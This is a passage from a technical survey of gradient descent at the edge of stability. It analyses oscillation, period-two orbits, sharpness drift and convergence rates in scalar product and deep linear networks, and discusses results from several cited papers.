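On the sharp side, the term with ab makes the oscillation grow, and the cubic term holds it back. The two balance when b² is about ½√η a. Meanwhile a falls slowly, so the oscillation narrows along a parabola. Treating the two-step map as a differential equation gives

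b² = ½√η a + η²/16

The last term is small but determines where the run ends. The error reaches zero at a = −η^(3/2)/8, slightly beyond the threshold, where the sharpness is about η/2 below 2/η. With η = 0.01, the predicted final sharpness is 199.995. The formula is accurate only for small step sizes. At η = 0.4 it predicts a gap of 0.2, but the run in the table ends only 0.045 below the threshold.

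Their theorem guarantees a final sharpness between 2/η − 20η/3 and 2/η when training starts in a narrow region just on the sharp side of the threshold. For a large unspecified constant K, the step size must be below 1/(8,000,000K²), the large weights may start above their threshold value by a fraction of at most about 1/(5K²), and the initial error in xy must be below 1/K. According to Kreisler and colleagues, the theorem covers only step sizes below 10⁻¹², in which case the large weights must start within about 0.00016% of their threshold value. Kreisler and colleagues' first theorem allows ordinary step sizes and a flow sharpness up to 41% above the threshold, though it gives less detail about the path.

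Outside the region covered by the proof, Zhu and colleagues found that the model at η = 0.2 has a fractal boundary between starting points that converge and those that diverge, whereas the boundary for two factors is smooth. From starting points near the fractal boundary, gradient descent oscillates chaotically before settling onto the parabola.

### Why two factors overshoot

The same calculation for two factors has no cubic term. If the large weight barely moves, the output is linear in the single small weight, so nothing limits the oscillation until it is big enough to move the large weight. Zhu and colleagues show that a and b then follow an ellipse around the threshold minimum. A run that starts some distance on the sharp side ends about as far on the flat side, so sharper starts lead to flatter minima. With two equal small weights, by contrast, the output is quadratic in their common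 value, and this curvature limits the oscillation.

The outcome therefore depends on the number of small weights, and depth matters only because it allows more of them. A product of three weights can behave either way. When Zhu and colleagues trained such a product with two of the weights equal, runs that started with one large and two small weights ended near 2/η, while runs that started with two large weights and one small one overshot, as with two factors.

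The small weights do not have to start equal. From (6, 0.1, 0.4) with η = 0.2, the two small weights quickly became equal and the run ended near the threshold. The same happened with seven weights, four of them small. Zhu and colleagues list this automatic pairing as an open problem, but the imbalance identity explains much of it, because the large weights multiply the term that closes the gap between two small ones. The small weights do not have to become exactly equal either. From (6, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2), they stayed slightly different, and the sharpness still ended close to 2/η.

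### A model that sharpens first

In all these runs the oscillation starts almost at once. In the networks that Cohen and colleagues trained, the sharpness first rose for a long time. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening*, obtain this rise by adding a second input to a two-layer network with one hidden unit. Input 1 has a large variance λ₁ ≥ 100 but is irrelevant to the target. Input 2 has a small variance λ₂ ≤ 1/λ₁ and equals the target. With output weight α and input weights β₁ and β₂, the loss is

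½λ₁(αβ₁)² + ½λ₂(αβ₂ − 1)²

The network should learn β₁ = 0 and αβ₂ = 1. One step of gradient descent gives

α′ = α − ηλ₁αβ₁² + ηλ₂β₂(1 − αβ₂)

β₁′ = (1 − ηλ₁α²)β₁

β₂′ = β₂ + ηλ₂α(1 − αβ₂)

The sharpness stays between λ₁α² and 1.12λ₁α², so it rises and falls with α. Fitting the relevant input steadily pushes α up. While β₁ is small, α therefore grows and the sharpness rises with it, which is called progressive sharpening. Once λ₁α² exceeds 2/η, the irrelevant input makes β₁ oscillate with growing amplitude, because each step multiplies β₁ by a number below −1, and the loss spikes. The term −ηλ₁αβ₁² then becomes large enough to push α down until β₁ shrinks again, and the cycle can restart.

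For η between 2/λ₁ and 0.1 and starting weights in a specified region, Liu and colleagues prove that α rises until λ₁α² reaches 1.5/η, if it ever does. From then on, the sharpness stays between 1.5/η and 4.71/η. The loss eventually goes to zero, and the limiting sharpness is at most 2/η. For a smaller set of starting weights, they also prove that one full cycle occurs, in which the sharpness rises above 2.37/η and then falls below 2/η + η. They see repeated cycles in simulations.

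Gradient flow can end at a much sharper minimum than gradient descent. If α and β₂ start equal, gradient flow reaches a minimum with sharpness at least λ₁ − 1. For λ₁ = 100 and η = 1/20, this sharpness is at least 99, while gradient descent ends at 40 or below. The initial flow sharpness is then well above 2√2/η ≈ 57, the most that Kreisler and colleagues' theorem allows for scalar products. Liu and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the flow sharpness that both decrease during training, so it still tends to fall.

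A larger step does not speed up learning in this model. Since α hovers around √(2/(ηλ₁)), the curvature in the direction of β₂ is about 2λ₂/(ηλ₁), so η times the curvature is about 2λ₂/λ₁ whatever the step size. With λ₁ = 100 and λ₂ = 0.01, the loss falls by only about 0.04% per step between spikes. Liu and colleagues prove a rate of this order for the part of training before αβ₂ reaches roughly one half.

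Their result applies to a modified gradient descent that clips β₁ whenever its size exceeds √10/(6√λ₁), or 0.053 for λ₁ = 100. The sharpness must also start at 1.1/η or more, so the proof covers only the last part of the rise to the threshold. They prove the full cycle only for a smaller set of starting points, which is empty unless ηλ₁ is at least 5.5, so this proof does not cover their main simulation, where ηλ₁ is 5.

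*Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* reports a similar sequence in deep linear networks with one neuron per layer. The sharpness first rises, and it rises more for deeper networks and larger datasets. It then hovers near the threshold, with occasional loss spikes, though the evidence for this second phase is experimental.

### Other targets and more outputs

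The theorems on scalar products assume a target of 1, but rescaling extends them to any positive target y. Dividing every weight by y^(1/L) turns a run with target y and step size η into a run with target 1 and step size ηy^(2−2/L). The flattest-minimum limit still applies. For example, with four weights and η = 0.2, φ can fall below 2/η only if the target is below about 1.84. *Convergence Rates for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (MacDonald, Min and colleagues, 2025) proves rates for scalar products below, at and above this limit.

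In the model of Liu and colleagues, a stable minimum always exists in the range they study. The flattest minimum has a sharpness of about √(λ₁λ₂), which is at most about 1, so it is stable for step sizes up to at least about 2. They use step sizes of at most 0.1.

Having only one output matters more, because the Hessian at a minimum of a scalar product has a single non-zero eigenvalue, so only one direction can oscillate. Liu and colleagues' model has two non-zero eigenvalues, but its starting conditions keep one of them small. Zhu and colleagues extend their theorem to vectors x and y, with the identity matrix as the target for xyᵀxyᵀ. The two vectors line up early in training, which reduces the problem to the four-weight case. The proof still needs a small, deliberate change to y during training to rule out convergence to an unstable minimum.

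Some evidence suggests that φ also falls in larger models. Kreisler and colleagues estimated it for fully connected networks, a VGG network and a ResNet trained on up to 1,000 images, by numerically following gradient flow from the current weights every 100 steps. In each case φ fell to about 2/η, though it rose slightly early in some runs. Their proof does not apply to these networks, because it relies on the exact formula for φ and on sorting the weights by size.

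Self-stabilisation, a more general theory by Damian, Nichani and Lee, does not fill this gap for scalar products. It assumes that training follows a path of points with sharpness at most 2/η and no gradient along the top eigenvector. In numerical tests with three weights, Kreisler and colleagues found that such points form two separate pieces, the stable minima and a set where the product is ½, so no such path leads smoothly down to zero loss. Liu and colleagues' model does have such a path, with β₁ = 0 and α capped at √(2/(ηλ₁)), along which the loss falls at every step.

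## Local analysis: rates below, at and above the limit

The theorems on scalar products depend on exact formulas for the imbalance, which most models lack. A more general approach is to study gradient descent only near the minima, where a few terms of a Taylor expansion describe it well. There, the weights jump back and forth across the set of minima while drifting slowly along it towards lower sharpness. The drift is faster when the jumps are larger.

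### Self-stabilisation

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) traced the link between the two motions to the third-order term of the loss in *Self-Stabilization*. Let p be the displacement, along the top eigenvector of the Hessian, from a reference point where the sharpness is exactly 2/η, and let e be the sharpness minus 2/η. By the quadratic calculation from the first section, each step multiplies p by about −(1 + ηe), so the oscillation grows while e is positive.

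Once p is large, the quadratic approximation fails. The next term in the gradient of the loss is ½p² times the third derivative of the loss, taken twice along the top eigenvector, and this third derivative equals the gradient of the sharpness. Since gradient descent moves against the gradient, it lowers the sharpness, and it does so on both sides of the valley because p² is always positive. Together,

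p′ ≈ −(1 + ηe)p

e′ ≈ e + η(α − ½βp²)

where β is the squared length of the sharpness gradient and α is the rate at which ordinary training raises the sharpness.

The sharpness therefore cycles around 2/η. While p is small, α pushes the sharpness up past 2/η. The oscillation then grows exponentially until p² exceeds 2α/β, when the sharpness starts to fall. Once the sharpness drops below 2/η, the oscillation shrinks and the sharpness begins to rise again. In an experiment by Damian and colleagues, a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10 with η = 0.02 reached the threshold 2/η = 100 after about 2,200 steps, and the sharpness then hovered there.

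Gradient descent provably stays close to a path that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. The proof assumes that α is positive along this path and that only one eigenvalue comes near 2/η.

At a minimum of a linear network, the loss gradient is zero, so α is also zero and the oscillation can only lower the sharpness. The two equations then keep e² + ½βp² nearly constant, so (p, e) moves along an ellipse, as Zhu and colleagues found for two factors. The ellipse is only a rough approximation far from the threshold. For the run from (3, 0.34) with η = 0.3, it predicts a final sharpness of 4.2, but the run ended at 3.2.

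### Two steps at a time

Oscillations can stay bounded even in a model with a single weight, which has no valley to move along. *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates* (Chen and Bruna, 2022) explains this by following every second iterate.

Let f₂, f₃ and f₄ be the second, third and fourth derivatives of the loss at a minimum, and let d be the distance from it. When η = 2/f₂, a single step turns d into roughly −d. Expanding two steps to third order, the squared terms cancel and

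d″ ≈ d − 2c d³, where c = (3f₃² − f₂f₄) / (3f₂²)

If c is positive, the oscillation slowly shrinks at this step size. At a slightly larger step size, with ηf₂ = 2 + ε, the linear part makes the oscillation grow by a factor of about 1 + ε per step. The cubic term cancels this growth when |d| is about √(ε/c), which leaves a period-two orbit around the minimum. If c is negative, the cubic term adds to the growth and the iterates leave the neighbourhood. Chen and Bruna prove that the orbit exists when c is positive and f₃ is not zero, and treat the case f₃ = 0 separately.

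The losses ½x² + ¼x⁴ and ½x² − ¼x⁴ have the same sharpness at zero, so both minima lose stability at η = 2. *On the Stability of Nonlinear Dynamics in GD and SGD* (Mulayoff and Stich, 2026) reports tests in which gradient descent on the first loss diverged as soon as η passed 2. On the second loss, it settled into an orbit and diverged only above η = 4.

For a squared loss ½(g(w) − y)², c is positive when g′g‴ < 6(g″)² at the minimum. A balanced scalar network of depth L has g(w) = w^L, which satisfies this condition for every L ≥ 2, so a product of two or more weights can oscillate above the step-size limit. At depth 1, which is ordinary regression, both sides are zero, so c is zero and gradient descent diverges above the limit.

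### The period-two orbit of the balanced network

For two equal weights with target 1, the orbit has an exact formula. With x = y = w, gradient descent on ½(1 − xy)² becomes

w′ = w + ηw(1 − w²)

Suppose it alternates between two positive values a and b. Then

b − a = ηa(1 − a²) and a − b = ηb(1 − b²)

Adding the equations and dividing by a + b gives a² − ab + b² = 1. Subtracting them and dividing by b − a gives a² + ab + b² = 1 + 2/η. Hence

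ab = 1/η and a² + b² = 1 + 1/η

It follows that (a − b)² = 1 − 1/η, so the orbit exists only for η above 1, the step size at which the minimum at w = 1 loses stability. At η = 1.1 the two values are 1.116 and 0.815, as in the first section. The approximation √(ε/c) gives a distance of 0.158 from the centre, and the exact distance is 0.151.

The derivative of one step is 1 + η − 3ηw². Multiplying its values at a and b gives the factor by which a small deviation from the orbit changes over one full cycle:

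(1 + η)² − 3η(1 + η)(a² + b²) + 9η²a²b² = 9 − 2(1 + η)²

This factor is 1 at η = 1 and falls as η grows. At η = 1.1 it is 0.18, so the run approaches the orbit quickly. The factor reaches −1 when (1 + η)² = 5, so the orbit loses stability at η = √5 − 1 ≈ 1.236.

The orbit also attracts nearby runs with unequal weights. Each step multiplies the difference x − y by 1 + ηr, where r is the error xy − 1. Over one cycle on the orbit these factors multiply to

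(2 − b/a)(2 − a/b) = 5 − 2(a² + b²)/(ab) = 3 − 2η

At η = 1.1, each cycle removes 20% of the difference.

Hofmann (2026) analyzes the rest of the range in *The Map Behind the Flow*. Most of these thresholds were already known from 1970s work on cubic maps, and Chen, Balasubramanian and colleagues had derived several of them for gradient descent. The table applies to almost every balanced start between zero and √(1 + 2/η).

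| Step size η | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.828 | Converges, and the loss falls at every step |
| 0.828 to 1 | Converges, but the loss can rise at some steps |
| 1 to 1.236 | Alternates between two points |
| 1.236 to 1.302 | Repeats after 4, 8, 16 or more steps |
| 1.302 to 2 | Chaotic, with intervals of periodic motion; above 1.598 the weights can also keep changing sign |
| Above 2 | Diverges |

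Bounded motion ends at η = 2 because larger step sizes can carry gradient descent past the point w = √(1 + 2/η). A step from this point leads to −w, and beyond it the weights grow in magnitude at every step. A step from between zero and this point reaches at most 2(1 + η)^(3/2) / (3√(3η)). Both expressions equal √2 at η = 2, and for larger η the second exceeds the first. At exactly η = 2, substituting w = √2 cos φ turns each step into a tripling of φ with a change of sign, much like the chaotic motion that Liang and Montúfar found on the edge of the convergence region.

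Hofmann extends the analysis to balanced scalar networks of any even depth. Except for divergence, the thresholds hardly change with depth when measured as multiples of the flattest-minimum limit. The two-point orbit loses stability at 1.236 times the limit for depth 2 and at 1.252 times as depth goes to infinity. The doubling sequence ends at 1.302 times the limit for depth 2 and at 1.327 times as depth goes to infinity. Motion can stay bounded up to twice the limit for depth 2, while the limiting map for infinite depth stays bounded at every multiple.

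### Drift along the minima

A network with unequal weights oscillates and drifts at the same time. MacDonald and colleagues describe both motions for any model with a single output and squared loss. They give each point near the minima two coordinates: the nearest minimum m, and a number z that measures the distance from it, with opposite signs on the two sides. After a suitable change of coordinates, one step of gradient descent is

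m′ ≈ m − (ηz² / 2c) ∇S(m)

z′ ≈ (1 − ηS(m)) z + z³

where S(m) is the sharpness at m and ∇S is its gradient along the set of minima. The number c is the quantity from the two-step calculation, evaluated in the direction across the minima, and z is about √c times the actual distance. Such a simplified set of equations is called a normal form.

The first equation is gradient descent on the sharpness, with a step size proportional to the squared oscillation. The second describes a flip bifurcation, in which a fixed point loses stability as its multiplier passes −1 and a period-two orbit replaces it as the attractor.

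In the two-weight model, the sharpness at a minimum is x² + y², and its slope along the hyperbola is 2|x² − y²|/√(x² + y²). The slope is zero only at the two flattest minima, so any persistent oscillation moves gradient descent towards one of them.

The damping coefficient c in the normal form explains why two factors overshoot the threshold while two equal pairs of weights stop close to it. For minima with sharpness S = 10, at the step size where each loses stability, c is 32/S³ = 0.032 for two factors and about 22 for the two pairs. The paired weights therefore damp the oscillation about 700 times more strongly, although the sharpness decreases along the valley at a similar rate in both models.

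MacDonald and colleagues derive the normal form and their convergence rates from four assumptions.

- The model is analytic near the minima, and its output has a non-zero gradient there, so the minima form a smooth surface with one dimension fewer than the weight space.
- Gradient descent never leaves a certain line segment through the flattest minimum, perpendicular to the surface. For scalar products with a positive target, this is the line on which all weights are equal.
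- The number c is positive.
- Near the flattest minimum, the sharpness is strongly convex along the surface, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction by at least a fixed amount.

Scalar products of depth 2 or more provably satisfy all four conditions for any non-zero target. The last result is surprising because the loss itself is not convex.

### Three ranges of the step size

Long-run behavior depends on how fast the oscillation dies out, because the drift along the minima is proportional to z². If the sum of z² over all steps is finite, the drift stops before it reaches the flattest minimum. The behavior changes at the flattest-minimum limit, a step size of 2/S*, where S* is the smallest sharpness of any nearby minimum.

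**Below the limit.** Suppose a run starts near a minimum that is too sharp for the step size, but a flatter one would be stable. The oscillation lowers the sharpness until, after finitely many steps, it stays below 2/η. MacDonald and colleagues bound the number of unstable steps by a constant times

z₀⁻² ((S₀ − S*) / (2/η − S*))^γ

where z₀ and S₀ are the starting values and γ is a positive constant. This bound grows as η approaches the limit. After the unstable period, z shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, and the run converges at a linear rate. Since the remaining values of z² have a finite sum, the run stops at a minimum that is not the flattest, unless it started exactly level with the flattest one.

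**At the limit**, η = 2/S* and the flattest minimum is exactly on the edge of stability. For a balanced start, the second equation of the normal form becomes z′ ≈ −z + z³, so 1/z² grows by about 2 per step and |z| falls like 1/√(2t) after t steps. Because the sum of 1/t is infinite, a run from an unbalanced start drifts far enough to reach the flattest minimum. The distances across and along the minima both shrink in proportion to t^(−1/2).

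This rate holds only if the drift is slow enough relative to the damping, a condition MacDonald and colleagues verify for scalar products. For the two-weight model with η = 1, the normal form predicts an error of about 1/√(2t) from an unbalanced start, which is still about 0.007 after 10,000 steps. A slightly smaller step size would reach much higher accuracy, but at a slightly sharper minimum.

**Just above the limit.** If η exceeds 2/S* by a small enough amount, the oscillation settles at |z| ≈ √(ηS* − 2). The drift then never stops, and the weights converge at a linear rate to a period-two orbit around the flattest minimum. Their distance to the orbit is multiplied by at most 1 − C(ηS* − 2) per step, for some constant C. Convergence is slow near the limit. With two weights, the difference between them shrinks by the exact factor 3 − 2η per cycle, so at η = 1.01 each cycle removes only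 2% of it.

MacDonald and colleagues tested all three cases on products of five scalars, with five starting points in each case. Below the limit, the oscillation grew at first and then died out quickly, and the runs ended at minima that were not the flattest. At the limit, some oscillations also grew at first, but all eventually decayed like a power of t. Above the limit, the oscillation approached a constant size while the distance to the flattest minimum, measured along the surface, fell exponentially.

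The period-two orbit is the first form of permanent oscillation to appear as the step size grows. At larger steps, the balanced model shows longer cycles and chaos, which the theorem does not cover.

### Several outputs and many flattest minima

When the model has a single output, gradient descent can oscillate in only one direction. The single-output restriction also excludes regression with several data points, because each data point adds an output. *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size* (MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) removed this restriction and the assumption that the flattest minimum is an isolated point.

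The second change is necessary for matrix networks. At their flattest minima, the layers can still divide the smaller singular values unequally, and the hidden direction that carries the largest one can rotate freely. For example, a network with two 2 × 2 layers has eight weights and a four-dimensional set of minima, and the flattest minima form a two-dimensional surface within that set.

In MacDonald and Vidal's normal form, the top eigenvector of the Hessian replaces the single direction across the minima. The flip bifurcation happens along this eigenvector, while displacements along the other eigenvectors with non-zero curvature shrink at each step. All three results still hold, including the t^(−1/2) rate at the limit. For matrix networks, they require a full-rank target whose largest singular value is strictly larger than the second, and layers at least as wide as the output. Simulations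 with three 2 × 2 layers agreed with the theorems in all three cases.

The new work also corrects a flawed proof for one of the coordinate changes behind the 2025 normal form. The corrected coordinates are less smooth, so the convergence proof at the limit also had to change. The result above the limit is now stronger. In the 2025 theorem, the region of permitted starting points shrinks to nothing as η approaches the limit from above, while in the new theorem it keeps a fixed size.

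Their result above the limit still applies only to steps slightly larger than 2/S*, where no second direction is unstable. Oscillation in several singular directions at once needs a separate analysis.

### Losses other than the squared error

Other authors kept the product of two weights but changed the loss, so the objective became l(xy), where l is a function of one variable with a minimum. Early results required l to grow more slowly than a quadratic. Ma, Kunin and colleagues (2022) showed in *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation* that such growth keeps the iterates of gradient descent bounded when the step is too large for convergence, although they may oscillate or behave chaotically.

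*Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"* (Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues, 2022) proves convergence with large steps for l(xy). The proof assumes that l is convex and even, that its slope never exceeds 1, and that l′(z)/z drops below its value at zero as z moves away from zero. *Trajectory Alignment* (Song and Yun, 2023) makes a similar assumption and uses the period-two orbits of l to describe the path of training. An even function has no third derivative at zero, so these conditions require a negative fourth derivative there if l is smooth enough. Many losses don't meet these conditions because their minima are asymmetric.

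Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, replaces all these conditions with the inequality of Chen and Bruna. A minimum of l is product-stable if

A = 3(l‴)² − l″l⁗ > 0

This removes the need for l to be even or convex everywhere, and a large third derivative can now offset a positive fourth derivative. Binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for two-class problems, satisfies the inequality at every point. So do the losses (zⁿ − a)² with n ≥ 2 and a > 0, which describe a network of depth 2n with two groups of n equal weights.

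For small η, Gan proves that runs starting close to a product-stable minimum, with sharpness slightly above 2/η, converge. The proof treats the product z = xy as a single weight that gradient descent trains on l with step size η(x² + y²). This effective step size changes slowly. At first z approaches the period-two orbit for the current value. The oscillation then gradually lowers x² + y², and the orbit shrinks until the run can converge. If the initial sharpness is far enough above the threshold for this process to develop, the final sharpness is approximately

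2/η − 3(l″)⁴η / A

For the paired four-weight network, this agrees with the gap of η/2 that Zhu and colleagues found, when we account for each variable representing two weights.

The theorem does not cover the ordinary two-factor model, because the plain squared loss has A = 0. Gradient descent on that model does not stop just below the threshold.

### From one variable to many

Chen and Bruna suggested that their inequality, applied along the sharpest direction, would also be necessary for stable oscillation with several variables. Mulayoff and Stich show that it is sufficient but not necessary, because motion in the other directions can help. Let v be the top eigenvector at an isolated minimum. Let λ_i be the eigenvalues of the Hessian, and let T_i be the third derivative of the loss taken twice along v and once along the i-th eigenvector. At the threshold, a small stable period-two orbit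 exists exactly when

3 Σ_i T_i²/λ_i > fourth derivative along v

The conjectured condition kept only the term for v itself. Their example is the loss

½x₁² + x₂²/10 + βx₁²x₂ + x₁⁴/10

Here the third derivative along x₁ is zero and the fourth is positive, so the old condition predicts instability for every β. But the oscillation in x₁ pushes x₂ to about −5βx₁², where the valley is less steep. Substituting this value of x₂ into the loss changes the coefficient of x₁⁴ from 1/10 to 1/10 − 5β²/2, which is negative when |β| > 0.2. In simulations, gradient descent settled into an orbit when |β| was above 0.2 and diverged when it was below, as the new condition predicts.

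The theorem applies to more than one variable, but it requires every eigenvalue of the Hessian to be positive. In linear networks, the Hessian has zero eigenvalues along the surface of minima, so the formula would divide by zero. Adding weight decay often avoids this problem. Without it, the weights keep drifting along the surface for as long as they oscillate.

Gan (2026), in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, adapts the criterion to this situation by summing only over directions with non-zero curvature and treating the drift along the surface separately. Suppose the corrected criterion holds at a minimum m, the top eigenvalue is unique, and the sharpness has a non-zero slope along the surface at m. Then gradient descent with η exactly 2 divided by the sharpness at m converges to some minimum from every start close enough to m.

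The theorem drops the requirement that the minimum be isolated. Unlike the normal forms of MacDonald and co-authors, it also does not require an invariant line through a flattest minimum. However, it gives no rate of convergence and does not apply at the flattest minima, where the slope of the sharpness is zero.

The framework also covers the plain squared loss, which product-stability excludes. For l(xy) with l(z) = ½(z − 1)², the corrected criterion gives 16η/(x² + y²)², which is positive at every minimum. Gan's formula omits the square in the denominator, but the sign is the same. The value is tiny at very sharp minima, which is consistent with the two-factor model's weak damping and overshoot.

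### Reaching the neighbourhood

All these multivariable theorems assume that training is already close to the minima, and most do not specify how close it must be. MacDonald and colleagues acknowledge that standard initial weights probably lie outside the required region, but they conjecture that gradient descent reaches it quickly during progressive sharpening. MacDonald and Vidal's extension has the same gap, and they expect their results to describe only the last part of training at the edge of stability. Gan's two papers do not explain how the sharpness first reaches the threshold either.

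For small models, some proofs also cover the approach to the minimum or orbit. Chen and Bruna prove that the balanced two-weight model converges to its period-two orbit from starting points that need not be close to it. Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues study losses l(xy) whose minima lie on the axes. They show that gradient descent from a point with y₀ > x₀ > 0 first follows gradient flow closely and nearly conserves y² − x², so it arrives near (0, √(y₀² − x₀²)). If l has curvature 1 at zero, the sharpness there is y₀² − x₀², so large-step effects begin when η exceeds about 2/(y₀² − x₀²).

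Larger steps can break that conservation long before the run settles, as in the two-factor run from (2.2, 0.3), which passed close to the saddle at the origin. An expansion around the minima cannot describe such a path. Liang and Montúfar's formula does describe it for two factors. For matrix networks with ordinary random initial weights, nobody has yet proved that large-step gradient descent reaches the region where these local theorems apply.

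## Matrix networks: oscillation in some directions and not in others

Some initial weights avoid this problem by splitting a matrix network into scalar products that never interact. The results on scalar products then apply to each product separately, and the same step size can be too large for some products and small enough for others.

### One scalar problem per mode

The singular value decomposition writes the target as M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal matrices and Σ is diagonal with entries σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ ⋯. Each singular value σ_i, together with its input direction v_i and output direction u_i, is a mode of the target. Suppose that every layer has the form

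W_j = Q_{j+1} D_j Q_jᵀ, with Q_1 = V and Q_{L+1} = U

where the matrices Q_j are orthogonal and the D_j are diagonal. Neighbouring Q's cancel in the product, which leaves U D_L⋯D_1 Vᵀ. The gradient for layer j is

W_{j+1}ᵀ⋯W_Lᵀ (W_L⋯W_1 − M) W_1ᵀ⋯W_{j−1}ᵀ

and the same cancellation turns it into Q_{j+1} times a diagonal matrix times Q_jᵀ. A step of gradient descent therefore changes only the diagonal entries. The Q's stay fixed for the whole run, at any step size, and the loss becomes a sum with one term per mode:

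½(d_{1,i} d_{2,i} ⋯ d_{L,i} − σ_i)²

where d_{j,i} is the i-th diagonal entry of D_j. Each mode is a product of L scalar weights with its own target σ_i. Weights of this form are called aligned.

Ghosh and colleagues use this reduction for square layers and distinct singular values. They start from small weights of size α, in several arrangements.

| Initial weights | Aligned? |
|---|---|
| Every layer is αI | Yes, if the target is symmetric |
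| Last layer zero, the others αI | Yes, for any square target |
| Last layer zero, the others α times an orthogonal matrix | Yes, for any square target |
| Last layer zero, the others Gaussian | Generally not |

The orthogonal start fits the form above, although they describe it as lying outside their aligned set. If the orthogonal matrices are P_1, P_2, ..., then Q_2 = P_1V, Q_3 = P_2P_1V and so on, and a zero matrix is compatible with any singular vectors.

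### Which modes lose stability

At the balanced minimum, every layer has the singular values σ_i^(1/L). Ghosh and colleagues compute all the eigenvalues of the Hessian there. Mode i contributes

S_i = Lσ_i^(2−2/L)

which is the smallest possible sharpness for a scalar product with target σ_i. Each pair of different modes i and j contributes two more eigenvalues, both equal to

σ_i^(2−2/L) + σ_i^(2−4/L) σ_j^(2/L) + ⋯ + σ_j^(2−2/L)

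This sum has L terms and lies between S_i and S_j. It is the curvature in directions that tilt the layers' singular vectors out of alignment. Aligned weights never move in these directions, so only the S_i affect their motion.

Mode i is unstable at the balanced minimum once η exceeds 2/S_i. Since S_i grows with σ_i, modes with larger σ_i lose stability at smaller η. In their main theorem, Ghosh and colleagues prove that if η lies between 2/S_p and 2/S_{p+1}, the p largest singular values of the product each alternate between two values, one below the target and one above it. The other singular values stay at their targets.

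The theorem describes balanced weights, so a second result has to explain why training approaches balance. For a start with the last layer at zero and the others at αI, Ghosh and colleagues adapt the argument of Kreisler and colleagues about scalar products. They prove that the gap between the squared weights of different layers in mode i does not grow if

2/S_i < η < 2√2/S_i

and α is small enough. For depth 3, σ = 10 and η = 0.032, their formula allows any α below 0.78. The upper limit on η comes from the requirement of Kreisler and colleagues that the flow sharpness be at most 2√2/η, which even the balanced minimum fails to meet at larger step sizes. The proof also takes for granted that no weight changes sign.

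The gap provably shrinks by a factor below 1 only on steps taken from below the target; on steps from above, the proof guarantees only that the gap doesn't grow. An oscillating mode keeps returning below its target, so its gap goes to zero, while a mode that settles keeps whatever gap remains. With two scalar layers and a target of 5, the limit 2/S is 0.2. The run with η = 0.1997 settled at an unbalanced minimum, while with η = 0.2010 the gap disappeared. For a three-layer network with a top singular value of 10, the limit is 0.0309. The gap levelled off with η = 0.030 and went to zero with η = 0.032 and 0.034.

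### How far above the limit the orbit lasts

The two results of Ghosh and colleagues have different upper limits on the step size η. The limit in the balancing result is 2√2/S_i. The theorem on oscillation sets η = 2/K and requires K to be above both S_{p+1} and S_p/(2√2), which allows η up to 4√2/S_p if S_{p+1} is small enough. This may be a factor-of-two error, since K > S_p/√2 would give the same limit as the balancing result. Their conference poster gives only the lower limit, η > 2/S_p.

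For the existence of the orbit, the poster is right. Measure the balanced weight in units of its value at the minimum, σ^(1/L), and pick any lower point u between 0 and 1. The upward step from u is proportional to u^(L−1)(1 − u^L). There is exactly one point v above 1 from which the downward step is equally long. The pair forms a period-two orbit when

ησ^(2−2/L) = (v − u) / (u^(L−1)(1 − u^L))

As u falls from 1 to 0, the right-hand side moves continuously from 2/L to infinity, so every step size above 2/S has such an orbit. This argument also corrects the published proof, whose update rule has an extra factor of L. The theorem's polynomial for the two values has the same extra factor, so it gives the wrong amplitudes.

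Training follows the orbit only if the orbit attracts nearby runs, which happens over a much smaller range of step sizes. At depth 2, the orbit loses stability when the step size reaches 1.236 times the limit 2/S, as Hofmann showed in an analysis of balanced networks. At depth 3, it loses stability at about 1.245 times the limit. The balancing result holds up to 1.41 times the limit, and the theorem on oscillation holds up to 2.83 times.

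### Three modes with nearly equal singular values

Ghosh and colleagues tested the theorem on a 50 × 50 target of rank 3 with singular values 10, 9.5 and 9. The network had three 50 × 50 layers and started from α = 0.01. The table gives the step size at which each mode should start to oscillate. It also gives the two values that a balanced mode alternates between at η = 0.036 under the correct recursion.

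| Singular value | S_i | Onset 2/S_i | Values at η = 0.036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64.6 | 0.0309 | 6.6 and 12.3 |
| 9.5 | 60.4 | 0.0331 | 7.1 and 11.3 |
| 9 | 56.2 | 0.0356 | 8.2 and 9.7 |

In the runs, sustained oscillations began at the predicted step sizes. Between the first and second of these step sizes, only the largest singular value kept oscillating. Between the second and third, two did, and above the third, all three did. The amplitude of each oscillation grew with the step size.

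When only the largest mode was unstable, the second singular value also oscillated for a while before it settled. Slow damping is a more likely cause than the one Ghosh and colleagues give, which is an unbalanced minimum too sharp for the step size. At η = 0.032, each step multiplies a small error in the second mode by about −0.93, so the error changes sign and shrinks slowly. Weights that start at 0 and 0.01 are also almost balanced by the time they reach a size of about 2.

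At η = 0.04, the singular values began to repeat every four steps instead of every two. This step size is within the theorem's range, which extends to about 0.10 for p = 3, but it is 1.29 times the limit for the largest mode. That mode's two-point orbit should lose stability at about η = 0.0385, so all three modes can oscillate stably with period two only when η is between 0.0356 and 0.0385.

Training can fail altogether near the top of the theorem's range. With η = 0.1 and a balanced start, the weight in the largest mode goes from 0.8 times its value at the minimum to 1.47, −8.8 and then about 113,000 times that value.

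The onset of oscillation also depends on depth. In another experiment, Ghosh and colleagues varied the number of layers in networks where the largest singular value was 0.5, and the boundary between steady and oscillating runs followed 2/S₁.

### Parallel paths

In a single chain of layers, imbalance comes from the initial weights. A network with several parallel chains can develop another kind of imbalance during training, even if the chains start out nearly equal. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) studies networks whose output is the sum of H such chains, called pathways. Each layer in a pathway starts as a small multiple of the identity, and the target is symmetric, so all the weights are aligned.

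If path h has L equal weights a_h in a given mode with target σ, the error is r = a_1^L + ⋯ + a_H^L − σ and one step gives

a_h′ = a_h − ηr a_h^(L−1)

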